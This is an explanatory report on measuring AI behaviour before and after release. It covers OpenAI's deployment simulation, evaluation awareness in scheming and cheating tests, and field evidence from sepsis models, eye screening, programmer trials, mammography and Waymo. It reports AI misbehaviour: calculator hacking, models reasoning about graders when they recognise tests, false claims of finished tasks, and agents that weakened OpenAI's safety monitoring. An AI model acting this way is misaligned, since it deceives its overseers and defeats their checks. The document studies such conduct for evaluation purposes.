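OpenAI's usual test for harmful content uses hard prompts, which made earlier models misbehave, and covers nine of the 20 categories. Over three releases, the rates in these nine categories changed 27 times, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 larger changes, and the hard prompts predicted 7. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

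Three of the six large changes that the hard prompts predicted wrongly concerned extremism. None of the models produced extremist content on those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 times. A test on which every model gets a perfect score cannot predict a change, so the original count is fair, but the simulation's advantage in the other categories is modest.

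Only four of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.4, for which the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results. It registered a first set before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a new set after the release. The other nine changes were studied retrospectively.

Williams and colleagues also compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the simplest possible prediction, that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They had expected the simulation to do better overall, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66), although it was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories.

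The simulation was more accurate than a prediction of no change from last year's rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation, because a prediction of no change must be off by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody can identify them before the release. But developers most need warning of large changes, and last year's rates can't provide it.

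The automated audit gives some further support. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that auditing a simulated deployment would have revealed it before release. This is only one case, though, and the behaviour was fairly common. The method also depends on the grader, which scores both the simulated and the real replies. If the grader misses a certain kind of lie in both sets, the forecast will still look accurate.

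### Unrealistic conditions and changed prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users send the new model different prompts. To separate these effects, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again after the release, with prompts that users had sent to the new model:

forecast / actual rate = (rate on old prompts / rate on new prompts) × (rate on new prompts / actual rate)

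On the right-hand side, both rates that mention prompts come from simulations of the new model, so the first fraction measures the effect of changed prompts and the second measures the effect of unrealistic conditions. Suppose the simulation gives 10 cases on old prompts and 20 on new ones, while the actual rate is 30. The forecast is then a third of the actual rate, because the changed prompts contribute a factor of 2 and the unrealistic conditions a factor of 1.5. The two errors can also partly cancel.

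For GPT-5.4, unrealistic conditions caused most of the largest errors. With perfectly realistic conditions, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software in the real product, which they have since corrected. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the prompts came from successive versions of one chatbot, and a major new feature could change them much more than those updates did.

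Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses for 120,000 coding sessions by its staff. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and, in read-only form, some online services.

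To check realism, OpenAI showed a third model, GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated session and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The second result is good evidence that the sessions look real, at least to GPT-5.4. OpenAI also found that simulated and real sessions with the same model had similar rates of misbehaviour, which is more directly relevant to forecasting.

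### A version for outsiders

Independent testers don't have access to ChatGPT's private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to its release. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, up from 1.75 with recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

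Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside tester could use WildChat to spot a behaviour that has become several times more common, but a 30% increase would be well within the method's error. WildChat may also work less well for other companies' models, because all its conversations come from people using older ChatGPT models.

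### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this makes the model behave better, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in use. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for any reasoning about how people or graders would check its work.

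| Source of the conversations | Copy says it is a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Tests for scheming check whether a model secretly works against its developers' wishes. On all three measures, the simulated deployment was much closer to real traffic than these tests were, as one would expect, since its prompts came from real users.

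The first column shows how easy the tests are to recognise, not whether GPT-5.2 was thinking about a test while it worked. The copy mostly relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. On AIME, the copy recognised nearly every question, but GPT-5.2 seldom reasoned about who would check its answers. The figure of 26.80% comes almost entirely from one of the 15 scheming tests, where the rate was 43.68%. The rate was 4% or lower in 13 of the other 14.

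A monitoring model judged that reasoning about being checked had a large influence on GPT-5.2's decisions in the scheming and cheating tests, and almost none in real traffic. Some of this difference may come from the situations, since the cheating tests include impossible coding tasks, which give a model more reason to think about the grader than an ordinary question does. Isolating the effect of recognising a test would require comparing the same tempting situation in two forms, one recognisable as a test and one not.

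If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour in that test is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. A simulated deployment gives better evidence for the situations in its sample.

### Rare and severe failures

OpenAI says deployment simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily.

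A stress test can find a failure like this with a handful of prompts if the tester thinks of the right situation, but it can't show how often the failure will occur in use. A model that gives dangerous advice in response to half of a tester's prompts could give it to users every hour or almost never, depending on how often they write similar prompts.

Testers can combine the two approaches by sampling more heavily where they expect failures and then correcting for it. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, and only in a risky type that makes up one in 1,000 conversations. Within that type, the failure rate is one in 10,000. A simulation of 100,000 such conversations should produce about ten failures, and dividing the measured rate by 1,000 gives the rate for all traffic. This works only if the tester knows which type of conversation contains the failures and the company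 has enough conversations of that type. It can't cover requests that users won't make until the new model has some new ability.

Past traffic also predicts deliberate misuse poorly, because attackers adapt to each new model. OpenAI therefore presents simulation as an addition to stress tests and attacks by expert testers. The rate matters most for a common fault, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, and a representative sample is the best way to estimate it. But if a failure could kill people, one confirmed example from a stress test may be enough reason to delay the release, even if the simulation never produced it.

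## Evidence from systems in use

Deployment simulation estimates how a model will reply to users, but whether a patient gets better also depends on what people do with the reply. Once a system is in use, researchers can observe this directly, mostly using four designs.

| Design | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside validation | Compare the system's outputs with records at a new site | Accuracy at that site | Whether anyone benefits |
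| Field study | Watch and interview the people who use it | Why it works or fails there | How common the problems are elsewhere |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide who gets the system | Its effect on people's results | Effects on people and tasks outside the trial |
| Monitoring | Count events across all use | Rates of fairly rare harm | What caused a difference |

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

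Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released a program that scores every patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The program is a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network, but hospitals still needed to know, as they would with a deep learning model, whether the developer's performance figures held for their own patients.

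Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) measured 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital, where guessing would give 0.5. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, so 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics, so the alerts could have helped few patients.

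The two sets of figures differ largely because Epic and the hospital defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A program trained this way can score well by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, much as the skin network used surgical ink. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

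*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results covering more than 900,000 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65, close to Michigan's. But chance explained almost none of the variation between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations. A hospital that hadn't tested the program on its own patients could have had anything from a useless tool to one as good as Epic promised.

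Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees, and each hospital can adjust the model to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

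| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time the developer's figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were about right, and the new version beat the old one at all four sites. Local testing is still necessary for choosing a threshold. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and possibly far fewer.

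The last row of the table covers patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using their scores, so the study left them out. At Michigan, the remaining patients made up 69.9% of sepsis cases, and the program caught 60% of them, so it gave a usable warning in only 42% of all sepsis cases.

The AUC also depends on what the researchers count. The figures in the table count each hospital visit once. When Wong, Currey and colleagues scored every prediction on whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. With a 12-hour window, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. The choice of sepsis definition probably helped the new version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that Epic trained it on the same clinical criteria that the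 four-site study used for scoring.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

External validation can show that a system is inaccurate at a new site, but often not why, and it misses problems that are never recorded. Researchers can learn about these by visiting the clinics, as Google's project to screen for diabetic retinopathy in Thailand shows.

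Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists. A Google network for checking photographs of the retina had done very well on stored images. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), it caught 97% of cases needing referral, compared with 74% for human graders. The 25,326 images came from Thailand's own screening programme, so the study tested the network on the relevant population, but all the images were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge.

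For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the network. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were too bright, and the system rejected poor images without grading them. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%). If the rejected images were as likely as the others to show disease, a network that detected 97% of cases in clear images would detect about 76% overall.

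Refusing to grade a blurred photograph is safer than guessing, but the clinic then told the patient to see a specialist, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. This could mean a long journey and a day off work, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, because each image had to go to a server for grading.

Google staff carried out this study of their own product, which makes its unflattering findings more credible. It can't show how common the same problems are in other countries, but it did give the developers possible fixes that a test on clear images would not have revealed: darkening the rooms, relaxing the image standard or letting a specialist review a refused photograph before the patient travelled.

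*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study of 7,651 patients in the Thai programme, found that the network was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, so accuracy wasn't the main problem. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, some because their images were ungradable or their eyesight was poor. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the network saved anyone's sight.

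### Trials with programmers

To learn what difference a system makes, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. A randomised trial provides this comparison by choosing at random who uses the system, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. AI tools at the time solved more than half of SWE-bench Verified, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

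A benchmark and a trial can give conflicting results like this because the trial measures all the time a person spends, including writing instructions, waiting, and correcting code that almost works. An expert who could have fixed the bug quickly has the least to gain. Surveys of users are a poor substitute for a trial, since these programmers were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

The result applies to early 2025. In August 2025, METR started a larger trial, with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect on time.

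METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back tasks for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Random assignment can't correct for this selection because it happens after the programmers have chosen their tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten four-hour tasks and AI would halve the time on five of them. AI would then save 25% of the total time. If the programmer submits only the other five, the trial will show no saving.

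A newer design compares two models, so nobody has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is an estimate of one model's improvement over another on a single task, so it can't show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

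In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive, but the firms' output rose by less than those gains would suggest. When programmers used AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for changes. The study isn't randomised, so firms that adopted early may have differed in other ways, but a trial of individual programmers would not detect this review bottleneck.

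### Trials with patients

A system can also help people more than its score suggests. In 2022 Tarabichi and colleagues published a randomised trial of Epic's first sepsis model in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland. When the model flagged a patient in one group, doctors saw the warning and a pharmacist received a message. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for flagged patients whose warning stayed hidden. The model may have been more accurate there than in Michigan, and the pharmacist's involvement probably explains some of the difference. Still, a hospital that rejected the model because of its AUC would have missed a cheap way to treat patients sooner.

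The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested AI in breast-cancer screening on more than 105,000 Swedish women. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program first scored each woman's risk, and only the high-risk images went to two radiologists. Earlier results showed that screening in the AI group detected 29% more cancers than standard screening, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

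Some of the extra cancers in those results might never have caused symptoms, and the screening could still have missed dangerous ones. The researchers therefore waited two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out an increase of more than about 18%. A health service can reasonably conclude that the AI saves radiologists' time without causing more cancers to be missed, but not yet that it saves lives.

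### How many miles prove a car safe?

A trial of 105,000 people can measure events that happen to one or two in 1,000. Fatal car crashes are far rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car's rate is lower takes

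3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) = 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't prove safety by test driving before they release a car.

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is close to the first figure of 275 million. But that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. Counting that death, even though the Waymo was stationary, raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

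More frequent events allow firmer conclusions. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even allowing for chance, the true reduction would still be about 85% or more. But Waymo doesn't count a crash in this row until it has the police report, so the number may rise.

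### Which human drivers?

The comparison depends heavily on the human figures. Waymo has to report even slight contact, while people often don't call the police after a minor crash. For the second row, Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82%. Waymo also weights the human rates by where its cars drive, but it can't adjust for the time of day because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

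Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million crashes reported to the police, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's rate normally counts its own vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

An outside study also found a large reduction, though a smaller one for minor crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, read descriptions of Waymo's crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The IIHS report *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* found 68% fewer such crashes than for human drivers over about 50 million miles. The estimate is based on 64 crashes, so chance alone could put it anywhere from about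 60% to 76%.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, based on few crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent reporting to the police. If people there rarely report small crashes, the human rate will look too low. Waymo's own figures fit this explanation, since they show 90% fewer injury crashes in the same city, and crashes with injuries are more likely to be reported.

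Streetsblog USA also objects to using the average human driver as the standard. It argues that beating the average is a modest achievement because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that this comparison shows the cars' effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Both points are fair. A city needs the comparison with present traffic to decide whether to allow the cars, but careful drivers deciding whether to ride in one need a comparison with drivers like themselves, which doesn't exist yet.

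Companies other than Waymo are harder to assess. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports the institute's complaint that patchy American data make accurate comparisons difficult. Even for Waymo, the institute's study relied on mileage data from the company.

### A fault that crash rates don't show

A low crash rate can hide a specific, recurring fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Austin's school district had counted about 20 cases since the start of the school year, including several after Waymo had already changed the software.

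Those cases were dangerous even without a crash, so they barely affected the crash figures in the table. The district found the pattern because its buses have cameras that record passing cars. Every Waymo runs the same program, so the whole fleet shares any fault in it. One software update can correct every car, but crash statistics from before the update describe a slightly different version of the software from the one on the road afterwards.

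### Incident lists

For most AI systems, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven, and the public evidence is a list of incidents. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*. A few days later, ABC News reported two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring.

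A list like this proves that a failure is possible and often shows how it happened. Developers can turn each case into a stress test for the next model. But the list doesn't give a failure rate unless we also know how many tasks the systems performed. Nineteen cases would be about one in 53,000 if there were a million tasks, and about one in 53 million if there were a billion.

Knowing the number of tasks wouldn't be enough to turn a developer's list into a rate, because the list contains only the cases that somebody noticed and decided to publish. A company that looks harder for misbehaviour can have a longer list than a careless competitor with worse agents. A growing list doesn't necessarily mean a rising rate either. Waymo points out that the number of crashes can rise while the crash rate falls, because the cars drive more. To estimate a rate, a developer would have to check a random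 sample of all tasks with the same care and report how many it checked.

### Watching for drift without labels

A measured rate can also go out of date, because performance can fall when patients, products or customers' habits change. The developer may not learn the right answers for months. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only when the loan falls due, and the Swedish researchers waited two years for data on interval cancers.

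Without labels, developers can still compare this month's inputs with last year's, or track how often the system gives each answer. If a pneumonia detector suddenly flags twice as many X-rays, developers should find out why. There may be an outbreak, or a new scanner may be producing images that the detector misclassifies. Because these checks don't use labels, they can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. They also miss concept drift, in which the right answers change but the inputs and the system's outputs don't.

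Testing a model in use eventually requires labeling new cases, which is expensive. Test-selection methods are designed to pick the most useful cases to label. Some are meant to find mistakes, usually by selecting inputs for which the network's predictions are uncertain. Others are used to estimate overall accuracy from a small set of inputs that resembles the full set, as measured by the activity in one of the network's hidden layers.

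In *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 11 such methods and found that their good reputation came from tests on original test data. The methods that look for mistakes do badly when the network is unsure but right, or confident but wrong. On such data, a measure of how many of the possible mistakes they find fell by up to 86.85%. Confident mistakes are a particular danger after a shift in the data, so these methods may fail when a developer most needs them. The methods that estimate accuracy could do worse than random selection if the layer they used was poorly chosen.

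A random sample avoids this weakness but is slow to reveal a drop in accuracy. If accuracy drops from 90% to 85%, a developer needs about 300 labelled cases for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, by the usual normal approximation. At 100 cases a month, that takes three months. It makes sense to choose some of the cases for labelling at random and the rest because they look suspicious.

In medicine, the system can also change its own labels. The four-site sepsis study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and a doubtful alert is then counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.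 Running a model silently, with its scores hidden from staff, avoids the problem, but patients get no benefit from the model during the test.

### What medical-device rules require

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended use. Manufacturers must also collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices with AI, to be accurate and robust throughout their lifetime. Their instructions must state how accurate they are. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028.

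The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence of safety and effectiveness before it allows most higher-risk medical devices on the market. Manufacturers must then report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. They can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for changes to a model, so that they don't need a new review for each update. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends testing AI devices on relevant patient groups and monitoring them for drift, but FDA guidance isn't binding.

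No general US rule requires manufacturers to keep measuring a medical device's accuracy once it is in use, although the FDA can require it for particular devices. Injury reports are a poor substitute because they depend on someone connecting the harm to the device. When a sepsis model fails to flag a patient, staff see no alert and may never suspect a software error.
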